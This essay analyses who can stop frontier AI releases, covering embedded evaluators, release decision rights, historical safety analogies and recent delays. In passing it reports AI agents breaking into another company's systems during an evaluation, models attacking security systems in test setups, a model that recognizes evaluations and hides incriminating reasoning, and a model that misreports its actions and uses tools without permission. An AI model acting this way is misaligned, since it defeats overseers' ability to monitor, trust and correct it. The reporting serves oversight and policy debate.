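Each organization has a defined task. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the systems meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful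 answers. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. A rule against holding shares doesn't cover an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it evaluates.

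Under Apollo's publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions limit its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction matters for deadlines because most of what the public knows about rushed testing at OpenAI came from employees and testers who talked to journalists. If an employee told Apollo that managers had cut a test short, Apollo might be unable to publish it, although it could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

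By early December, the limits on access had become a public dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from answering its main questions. Apollo's freedom to describe the conditions of its work had therefore proved useful within weeks.

Evaluators also need more than access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, on the importance of expertise and repeatable tests. If a test is repeatable, a second evaluator can check the first one's results, which matters more when the evidence is confidential.

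### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made a similar promise in September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The Accord's four layers are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). It is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

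The Accord at first had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported in December that each company had agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for its safety controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

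These dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired someone, but not whether that person is independent. A company could meet the first deadline with a team that reports to its head of product, and the second with an auditor that earns most of its income from AI companies. The six questions about pay, schedule, access, reporting lines, shares and publication would be a reasonable minimum for each company to answer when it announces its appointments.

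### Boeing's in-house certifiers

Aviation companies have had employees check their own company's products for much longer than AI developers have. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well and have duties to the FAA, but Boeing pays them.

After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the aircraft's certification. Its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), cites an internal Boeing survey conducted in November 2016, during that process. Of the employees who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

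The survey measured perceptions, so it can't show how many approvals were wrong, and it had no comparison group of certifiers who worked for someone else. But it shows that a formal duty to a regulator didn't make these employees feel safe from their employer. Evaluators inside AI companies generally don't have even that duty.

Boeing later reorganized the management of these employees. In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had required the FAA to convene reported that the new structure had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that some remained, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. This is the best evidence that changing reporting lines is not enough to make evaluators independent, because a manager who can no longer direct an evaluator's work may still influence that person's pay.

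### Columbia and the launch calendar

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003, vol. 1) concluded that NASA's organization had also contributed to the accident.

NASA was committed to launching a key part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screen saver that counted down to that date. In October 2002, foam struck a shuttle's booster. NASA flew two more shuttles, the second of them *Columbia*, before it finished analysing that strike. During *Columbia*'s flight, engineers asked three times for images of the possible damage, but managers did not obtain them.

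NASA had safety staff in the years before the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they depended on the shuttle programme for their resources and lacked the means to do detailed analyses, so cost and schedule could influence their judgments without anyone intending it. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the safety requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

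One of the board's models was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit whose engineers independently check rockets for the US Air Force before launch. The board cited a failure rate of 2.9% for launches checked this way, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. Independent checking can't account for the whole difference, since the rockets, missions and budgets differed, and a customer willing to pay for thorough checks probably paid for other precautions too.

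Even so, Aerospace was free of the launch schedule and had enough engineers and data to redo the analysis, while NASA's safety staff had neither advantage. External AI evaluators are usually free of the developer's schedule but depend on the developer for data, whereas a company's own evaluation team usually has the data but works to the company's release date.

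## Who can stop a release?

Evaluators can be independent of the launch schedule and still have no say in whether the launch happens. When their results are late or alarming, the effect on the launch depends on the powers of the people who receive them. Those people may only be able to advise. They may have a right of approval, which means the launch can't go ahead until they agree, although someone may be able to overrule or replace them. Or they may have a veto, which means they can stop a release and the company's executives can't overrule them.

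### One launch under each power

Suppose a company has told its customers that it will launch a model on Tuesday. On the Friday before, the cyber tests are complete, but a biology uplift study needs another eight days. The chief executive wants to keep the launch date.

If a company's safety group can only advise, the chief executive can overrule its recommendation to delay, decide that the finished tests are reassuring enough, and launch without breaking any rule. The launch can also go ahead before the group has finished writing its recommendation.

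If a risk officer has to approve a launch, the officer can block it by declining to sign. The chief executive then has to persuade the officer or get around the rule, for example by appointing a different officer or classifying the model as a minor update that needs no approval.

Neither trick works if a committee of outside directors can veto the release. But the launch goes ahead unless the committee acts, so the committee has to learn by Monday that the study is unfinished. If it finds out on Wednesday, people will already be using the model, and the committee can only withdraw it. Even that is impossible if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

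A veto works only if its holder knows enough to use it, whereas a launch that requires approval can't go ahead until the approver signs. But required approval offers little protection if the chief executive can replace an approver who refuses. The strongest arrangement combines the two by requiring a signature from someone the chief executive can neither overrule nor remove.

### Decision rights at five developers

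The table compares five developers' rules. Anthropic's come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current on 2 December. OpenAI's come from its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), its Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) and its 2025 agreements with two state attorneys general. The other rows use Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025). Companies often revise these documents, so later versions may differ.

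| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who is told afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts draft a Risk Report, and other staff criticize it | The chief executive and the RSO. The board and the LTBT must also approve if the case relies heavily on comparison with other developers' risks | Nobody named in the policy, though the board has general authority over the chief executive | The board and the LTBT |
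| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | The board. Its Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release | The Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports |
| Google DeepMind | The teams that prepare the safety case | Internal governance bodies | Not stated | Government authorities, if a model poses a serious risk that the company has not mitigated |
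| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | Staff "risk owners" for areas such as cyberattacks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Where an entry is blank, someone may still have the power to stop a release, because a company's board can normally overrule its managers whether or not a safety policy says so. But a director who wants to stop an imminent launch is in a much better position with a written right to do so, and staff are more likely to bring a problem to a body that has that right.

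Google DeepMind's rule is stricter than it may look in the table because it requires approval. A model that has reached one of the company's capability thresholds can't be generally released until a governance body finds the safety case adequate. The weakness is that these bodies are internal councils, and the framework doesn't establish whether Google's executives can overrule them.

### Two signatures at Anthropic

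At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on any development or deployment plans that follow from a Risk Report, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are told afterwards. In the example, if those two officers were willing to launch without the biology study, the policy would allow it, and the directors could be told on Wednesday.

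There is one exception. Companies sometimes argue that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose the same risk, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

Outside approval is well placed here because a company in a race will find the argument "our competitor has already released something just as dangerous" persuasive, and it can justify almost any launch date. But the policy doesn't name anyone to decide when the argument has played a major role. If the chief executive and the RSO decide this, they can avoid the extra approval by resting the case on their safeguards and mentioning competitors only in passing.

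The approval also applies to the periodic Risk Report, not to a launch. The policy sets out no approval procedure for the separate analysis that Anthropic must provide when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports. The RSO's duties include approving "relevant" deployment decisions, but which decisions are relevant is another judgment call, and the RSO is also responsible for judgment calls about what the policy means.

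In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund suggest a simpler trigger, which would require the board to sign off on any model above a certain capability level. They think this would be a relatively small burden. It would also be easier to check whether a model had crossed that level than to judge how much weight one argument carries in a long report. A company could still avoid the vote by understating a model's abilities. Williams and Freund note that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy created such an incentive, because crossing a threshold could require very costly protections or even a pause. A board vote is much less of a burden than a pause, so companies should be less tempted to understate.

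### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The RSO is Anthropic's closest equivalent to a risk officer with power over launches. The officer approves deployment decisions, interprets the policy, and proposes changes to it. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, makes sure there are enough resources to carry it out, and handles reports that someone has broken it.

Two people are known to have held the post, both co-founders of the company. Sam McCandlish, who was also chief technology officer, held it for the first year. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. Both therefore had to approve the release of models they had a senior role in building. The Columbia board proposed its technical authority to keep such roles separate.

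Anthropic's co-founders have large financial stakes in the company. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each of the seven held between 237 and 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion, after the company went public in November 2026. If a delayed launch took 1% off the share price, each founder would lose about $200 million on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would reduce each founder's personal loss to about $40 million, but the pledges aren't legally binding. Anthropic's ban on financial interests covers the external reviewers of its Risk Reports but not the RSO.

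A co-founder has advantages in the role. A launch manager can't easily intimidate Kaplan, who understands the models and stands to lose $20 billion if a disaster destroys the company. A junior risk officer without shares would be formally more independent, but might find it much harder to tell Dario Amodei that a release can't go ahead as planned. Still, the arrangement relies more on one person's character than on the rules of the post.

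Those rules have large gaps. The RSO is "a designated member of staff", but the policy doesn't specify who designates the officer, for how long, or who can remove them. It also has no rule for resolving disagreements between the RSO and the chief executive.

The policy is most naturally read as requiring both the chief executive and the RSO to agree, since they make the determination together. If so, the RSO can block a launch by refusing to sign, but this right of approval is a veto only if the chief executive can't replace the RSO. The policy doesn't require anyone to report a disagreement to the board or to record a dissenting RSO's reasons. The board receives the decision and the internal feedback on the report, so it could learn of a dispute only if someone chose to mention it. The same two officials propose changes to the policy, including to rules they find inconvenient, and the board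 approves changes after consulting the LTBT.

Three rules would close most of these gaps: the board appoints and removes the RSO, a launch needs both signatures, and any disagreement goes to the outside directors before the launch date.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Its main power is over the board. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public.

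Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the Trust elects four of seven directors and can stop company decisions. The Trust's one direct way to stop a release is to withhold its approval from a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk. Otherwise it has to work through the board, which would take too long if the release were only a few days away. The trustees would have to learn of the problem, persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and wait for the new majority to instruct or dismiss the chief executive.

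*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an early description of the Trust, mentions a right to advance notice of certain key actions by the board. That notice might help with a merger but would help less with a model launch, which Anthropic's policy leaves to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO).

The Trust also has less control over the board than its four of seven seats suggest. The co-founders jointly own one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors the Trust doesn't choose. According to the Chinese outlet Ifeng, relaying a TechCrunch report, if the Trust fills a particular one of its four seats, or removes that seat's occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and put it to an employee vote. The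 Trust therefore controls only three seats outright, the same number as the founders.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in October 2026: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. The trustees are capable and have reputations of their own, which should make them harder to pressure. But none of them is an obvious choice to judge whether an unfinished uplift study matters, so they need an adviser who doesn't report to the chief executive.

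Anthropic has partly provided this. Since April 2026, it has had to brief the Trust regularly, get the Trust's approval for its choice of external reviewers, and arrange an external review of a Risk Report whenever the Trust asks for one. These reviews usually come too late to affect the current launch, but they can prepare the trustees for the next one.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. This would better protect directors against an investor lawsuit if they delayed a launch for safety reasons, but it doesn't oblige them to delay. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly" (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Sharma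 (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic has been public only since November, so there is very little experience on which to base an answer.

### OpenAI's advisers and its committee

OpenAI separates the roles more clearly. Under its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, which is the weakest of the three powers. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision on deployment and may accept the remaining risk. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one year and its chair for two, so the person the group advises controls its membership.

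In the example, the group could recommend waiting for the biology study and the chief executive could launch anyway. But OpenAI promises in its governance framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and to document why it considers the risk acceptable, "as informed by" the group's recommendations. A chief executive who overruled the group would therefore have to leave a written justification, which is a modest but useful deterrent if someone with more power reads it.

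At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee is supposed to be able to stop a release. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. When OpenAI made it an independent oversight body in September 2024, it gave the committee authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Under the Preparedness Framework, the board can also reverse a decision by the company's leaders.

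OpenAI went further in its agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it restructured in October 2025. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds, and the chief executive can't overrule it. Unlike Anthropic's policy, this commitment was made to outside parties, so OpenAI can't drop it simply by editing a document on its website.

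Launches don't require the committee's sign-off. They go ahead unless it objects, so it depends on the company's leaders to brief it accurately and in time. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs it, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a release to be delayed, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped one. If it never has, outsiders can't tell whether it saw no need to or was afraid to.

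Material changes to the governance framework go to the committee "for oversight", a weaker requirement than approval. In the European Union, an Irish subsidiary provides OpenAI's models, and its own board oversees their risks there. In principle, those directors might object to a European launch, but OpenAI doesn't set out what they could do if the parent company went ahead.

The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the risks in the world have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's rule has fewer conditions but requires approval from its board and the LTBT, whereas OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, which its board can reverse.

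### The Deployment Safety Board

A release rule at OpenAI once failed for lack of information. Before OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework, it ran a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor, which put OpenAI's models into its own products. The board was supposed to review new models for major risks before either company released them.

According to a June 2024 *New York Times* article by Kevin Roose, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. He said he had been told that Microsoft ran the tests without the safety board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of them.

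Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told Roose that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft changed its account and said Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. It said the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later. Microsoft has therefore confirmed the most important part of the story, though Kokotajlo's claim that the board then failed to act is second-hand.

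The other dispute is about what OpenAI's directors were told. In *The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey reported that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Hagey also reported that nobody had told the directors about the Indian test, and that one of them learned of it from an employee in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

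According to Hagey, Altman later told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need to go through the safety board. When she checked with the company's top lawyer, he denied saying this.

Toner made a broader accusation in a 2024 podcast, saying that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. OpenAI responded that an outside law firm had reviewed Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. That finding is about why the directors dismissed him and doesn't settle whether his statements about the approvals were accurate. He could have made an honest mistake about which of three features had passed.

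Even on the most charitable account, the case shows how a required approval can fail without anyone overruling it. Microsoft had the model and the servers, so it could start a test whether or not the board had met. OpenAI's directors could have objected only if they knew about the test. A company can prevent unapproved releases with software that blocks customers' access to a model until the approver enters a code. Directors are also more likely to hear about a release if the approver, rather than the chief executive, reports to them on what has passed.

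### Risk officers in banks

Nobody has measured whether a stronger RSO would make AI releases safer. Banks have had chief risk officers for decades, and bank losses are easier to count. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied 72 large, publicly listed US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010.

Ellul and Yerramilli scored each bank's risk management every year. The score rose if the bank had a chief risk officer, if that officer was an executive and one of the bank's five best-paid, and if the officer's pay was close to the chief executive's. It also rose if the directors on the risk committee had banking experience and the committee met often. They then compared the scores with several outcomes, including "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 days).

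Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score one year was associated with lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets the next. Some of the comparisons followed the same bank over time, so permanent differences between cautious and reckless banks can't explain all of these results.

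A difference between banks that changes over time could still explain the result. A board that becomes more worried about risk may both promote its risk officer and tell its traders to hold less dangerous assets. In that case, the promotion would reflect the board's caution rather than cause it. The score also measures the officer's standing, such as pay and rank, but not whether the officer could stop a trade. Bad days for a bank's shares are common enough for researchers to average over many years, whereas a catastrophic AI release would be rare, and much of its harm would fall on people who own no shares.

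Other research makes it doubtful that having an RSO helps by itself. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that large US banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more risky new derivatives. They suggest that other managers felt free to take more risk because an expert was in charge of it. The same could happen at an AI company if its product managers came to see danger as the RSO's responsibility.

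Whom a risk officer reports to may matter more than the officer's title. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better shareholder returns in the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. This too is a correlation, but US bank regulators have acted on the same idea. The Federal Reserve requires the chief risk officer of a large bank holding company to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Guidelines from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency require a large national bank's board or risk committee to approve the appointment, removal and pay of its top risk executives. Anthropic could copy that rule for its Responsible Scaling Officer without giving the officer any new power over launches.

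### The case against a strong veto

A veto can do harm, and the person who holds it will sometimes be wrong. Holding a model back for two months keeps people from using it during that time, including biologists looking for a drug and programmers fixing security flaws. Anthropic makes a related argument in its current policy, that if the more careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

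In an example with invented numbers, 5 of every 100 planned launches are dangerous. A good reviewer stops 90% of the dangerous launches and mistakenly stops 10% of the safe ones. The table compares that reviewer with three other arrangements. When an arrangement has two reviewers, they are equally good and make errors independently.

| Who can stop a launch | Dangerous launches stopped, of 5 | Safe launches stopped, of 95 |
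|---|---|---|
| One good reviewer | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Either of two good reviewers | 4.95 | 18.05 |
| Two good reviewers, only if both object | 4.05 | 0.95 |
| One reviewer chosen for compliance, who stops 20% of dangerous launches and 1% of safe ones | 1 | 0.95 |

Even the good reviewer is mistaken in about two of every three stops, because safe launches are much more common than dangerous ones. The arrangement is still worthwhile as long as a dangerous launch does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a mistaken stop (9.5 ÷ 4.5). This condition is easy to meet if a mistaken stop delays a launch by a few weeks and a dangerous launch could help someone start an epidemic. It is harder to meet if each stop lasts for months or the danger is modest.

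Requiring two people to object to stop a release removes nine-tenths of the mistaken stops, but lets through about one dangerous launch in 100 instead of one in 200. In practice the gain would be smaller, since both reviewers would read the same evaluation report and be misled by the same errors. A chief executive who wanted to release would also have two people to pressure and would need only one of them to yield.

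The compliant reviewer is the most worrying case, because this person stops only one in five dangerous launches, yet everyone else takes the signature to mean that someone has checked. A chief executive also has more reason to appoint a friend when the post has more power. Strengthening the veto without changing who appoints the reviewer could therefore leave a company less protected than it would be with a blunt adviser.

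Time limits answer much of the objection that stopping a release blocks its benefits. An officer could have the right to hold a launch for 20 business days, with written reasons, after which it would go ahead unless the outside directors agreed to extend the hold. A mistaken stop would then delay the launch by about four weeks at most, unless the directors wrongly extended it. The officer could also have milder options, such as releasing the model only to vetted users until the tests are done. An officer who could only halt a trillion-dollar company's flagship product outright would hesitate to do so over an unfinished study, whereas one who could impose a shorter delay might reasonably ask for eight days.

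## Have developers held back models when commercial stakes were high?

The right to stop a release proves little until someone uses it when the company stands to lose by stopping. A delay is good evidence that a company's safeguards hold under commercial pressure if it meets three conditions. First, the company must have lost something by delaying, such as sales or its lead over a rival. Second, a test result must have caused the delay, since companies also delay launches because of bad publicity or unfinished software. Third, the company must have been following a rule written beforehand, which makes it more likely to act the same way next time.

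OpenAI's delay of an "open-weight" model, one that anyone can download and run, was sensible, but it is weak evidence that developers hold back models when commercial stakes are high. In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed the launch indefinitely to allow more safety tests. The launch was a week away and had already been moved back from earlier in the summer. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes his reason: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." OpenAI released the model in August. The model was going to be free, so OpenAI gave up little revenue by waiting, and Altman did not report that any test had gone badly. OpenAI's framework did require testing before release, so the delay was at least consistent with a rule.

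### What the public gets to see

Companies have good reasons to publicize restraint. It reassures regulators, and warning that a model may be too dangerous to release also advertises its power. Managers who overrule a safety objection have no reason to announce it, so the public hears about such cases mainly from employees and testers who take a risk by talking, as they did about GPT-4o and o3.

In an invented example, employees raise serious objections to 20 launches because of test results. Companies delay 5 of the launches and overrule the objections to the other 15. They announce 4 of the delays, and an employee leaks 1 of the overruled objections. Based on these 5 public cases, companies appear to hold back 80% of the time, when the actual figure is 25%.

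The public record can also make companies look worse than they are, because a rule that works well often causes no delay that outsiders can see. A team that knows it will need stronger protections starts building them early, and if the protections aren't ready in time, managers can postpone an unannounced launch date.

Anthropic's stricter "ASL-3" protections may be an example. Its policy required them for models that could help people with fairly modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says this rule pushed it to build better filters for dangerous content. It activated the protections in May 2025 as a precaution, because its tests had not settled whether its models had crossed the threshold. The rule and the inconclusive tests changed what the company shipped but caused no delay that outsiders could measure. However, this is Anthropic's own account, and the company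 describes the costs as reasonable, so the case doesn't show what it would do if they were high.

### Astra, August 2026

OpenAI's slowdown of Astra is the strongest public case of restraint. Based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability, and it announced this the next day. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In response, OpenAI expanded its testing of safeguards and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

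OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations got access first and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would follow within days.

OpenAI's framework already had a rule that covered the slowdown. Once a model reaches the Critical threshold during development, it needs adequate safeguards, "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI applied this rule before it confirmed, on 1 September, that Astra had reached the threshold. The framework leaves such decisions to OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group.

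The cost is harder to establish. OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so nobody outside the company knows how many of the 27 days were delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported only that the pause could push back a release whose timing was already unclear. A delay costs a company only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in over the one it already sells. To use invented figures, a company that earns $100 million a day and expects a new model to add 5% loses $5 million for each day of delay, or $135 million over 27 days. The loss grows if customers leave for a rival in the meantime.

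OpenAI said that its security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of AI for cyber defense as a critical revenue stream, but the company gave only a small group of testers full access to Astra's cyber abilities. Anthropic had made a similar compromise in June, when it released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model.

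### How much did the test results matter?

Part of the slowdown was a response to a security incident and began before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that after the incident the company paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to make its systems more secure. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Axios reported that, at a conference earlier in the week of the announcement, a member of OpenAI's technical staff had described "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

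Political pressure is another possible explanation. The Trump administration is a more plausible influence on OpenAI's first statement about Astra than Senator Bernie Sanders, since it was briefing selected companies that week on a plan to evaluate models before release. OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily. Sanders had warned companies that the Senate might act if they did not slow down, and TechSpot noted that OpenAI announced its wider slowdown little more than a week later, on 18 August. Given that date, his warning probably came after the first statement about Astra and can't explain it.

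The test results seem to have caused the extra safeguards for Astra and probably some of its release delay, while the break-in seems to have caused the two-week training pause. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI also has some evidence that it used the time well. When it tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none.

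The second result is less reassuring than it looks because, as the AI policy publication Transformer pointed out, Astra was unusually good at recognizing evaluations and could alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. A model that recognizes a trap may avoid it without being any safer elsewhere. The case is good evidence that a company will slow down under its own rule. It is weaker evidence that the company will pause for long enough, because OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough for release.

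### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after launching its predecessor, Astra. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the company had planned to put the new model into ChatGPT and Codex in October. An AFP report, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), noted that the confirmation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. The timing was awkward because the company had one fewer model to present there.

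GPT-6.1 failed alignment tests, not capability tests. Alignment tests measure whether a model behaves as its developers and users want. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Both faults are more serious because the model was also better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

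This case clearly passes the second test, because researchers raised concerns about evaluation results and the company dropped the model. OpenAI also gave up a more capable product that was days or weeks from launch. But the commercial pressure may have been weaker than it seems, because OpenAI had a flagship model less than a month old and expected later models to be even more capable.

The two faults would also have annoyed paying customers. A business that uses an AI agent to edit its files wants to know which files the agent changed, so the product team has its own reason to fix a model that misreports its work. Safety and commercial interests conflict more over dangerous capabilities, because skill at finding security flaws may make a model more valuable. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if a popular, well-behaved model turned out to have a dangerous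 ability.

It isn't clear that a prior rule required the cancellation. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model fell just short of its safety standard, which suggests that OpenAI had such a standard. By early September, OpenAI had also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block staff from using a new model, but this rule covered internal use, not release. The framework's thresholds concern capabilities. It bears on alignment indirectly, because OpenAI's safeguards for a model with Critical cyber ability have to cover harmful actions the model takes on its own.

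On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the evidence a company should have before continuing its most advanced training runs. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make them standard practice. The public doesn't know who made the final decision on GPT-6.1. Jain explained the decision, but OpenAI's framework gives the chief executive or a designee final authority over releases.

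Outside researchers welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people were debating the decision because, he said, nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

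### Anthropic's next training run

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so Anthropic was delaying the development of a model rather than the release of a finished one. Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the decision.

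The delay therefore fails the second test, since no known evaluation result caused it. It also fails the third, because the delay is voluntary and Anthropic could shorten it. Amodei described it as one of several voluntary steps towards the legislation he was proposing, which Anthropic hopes to "formalize over time".

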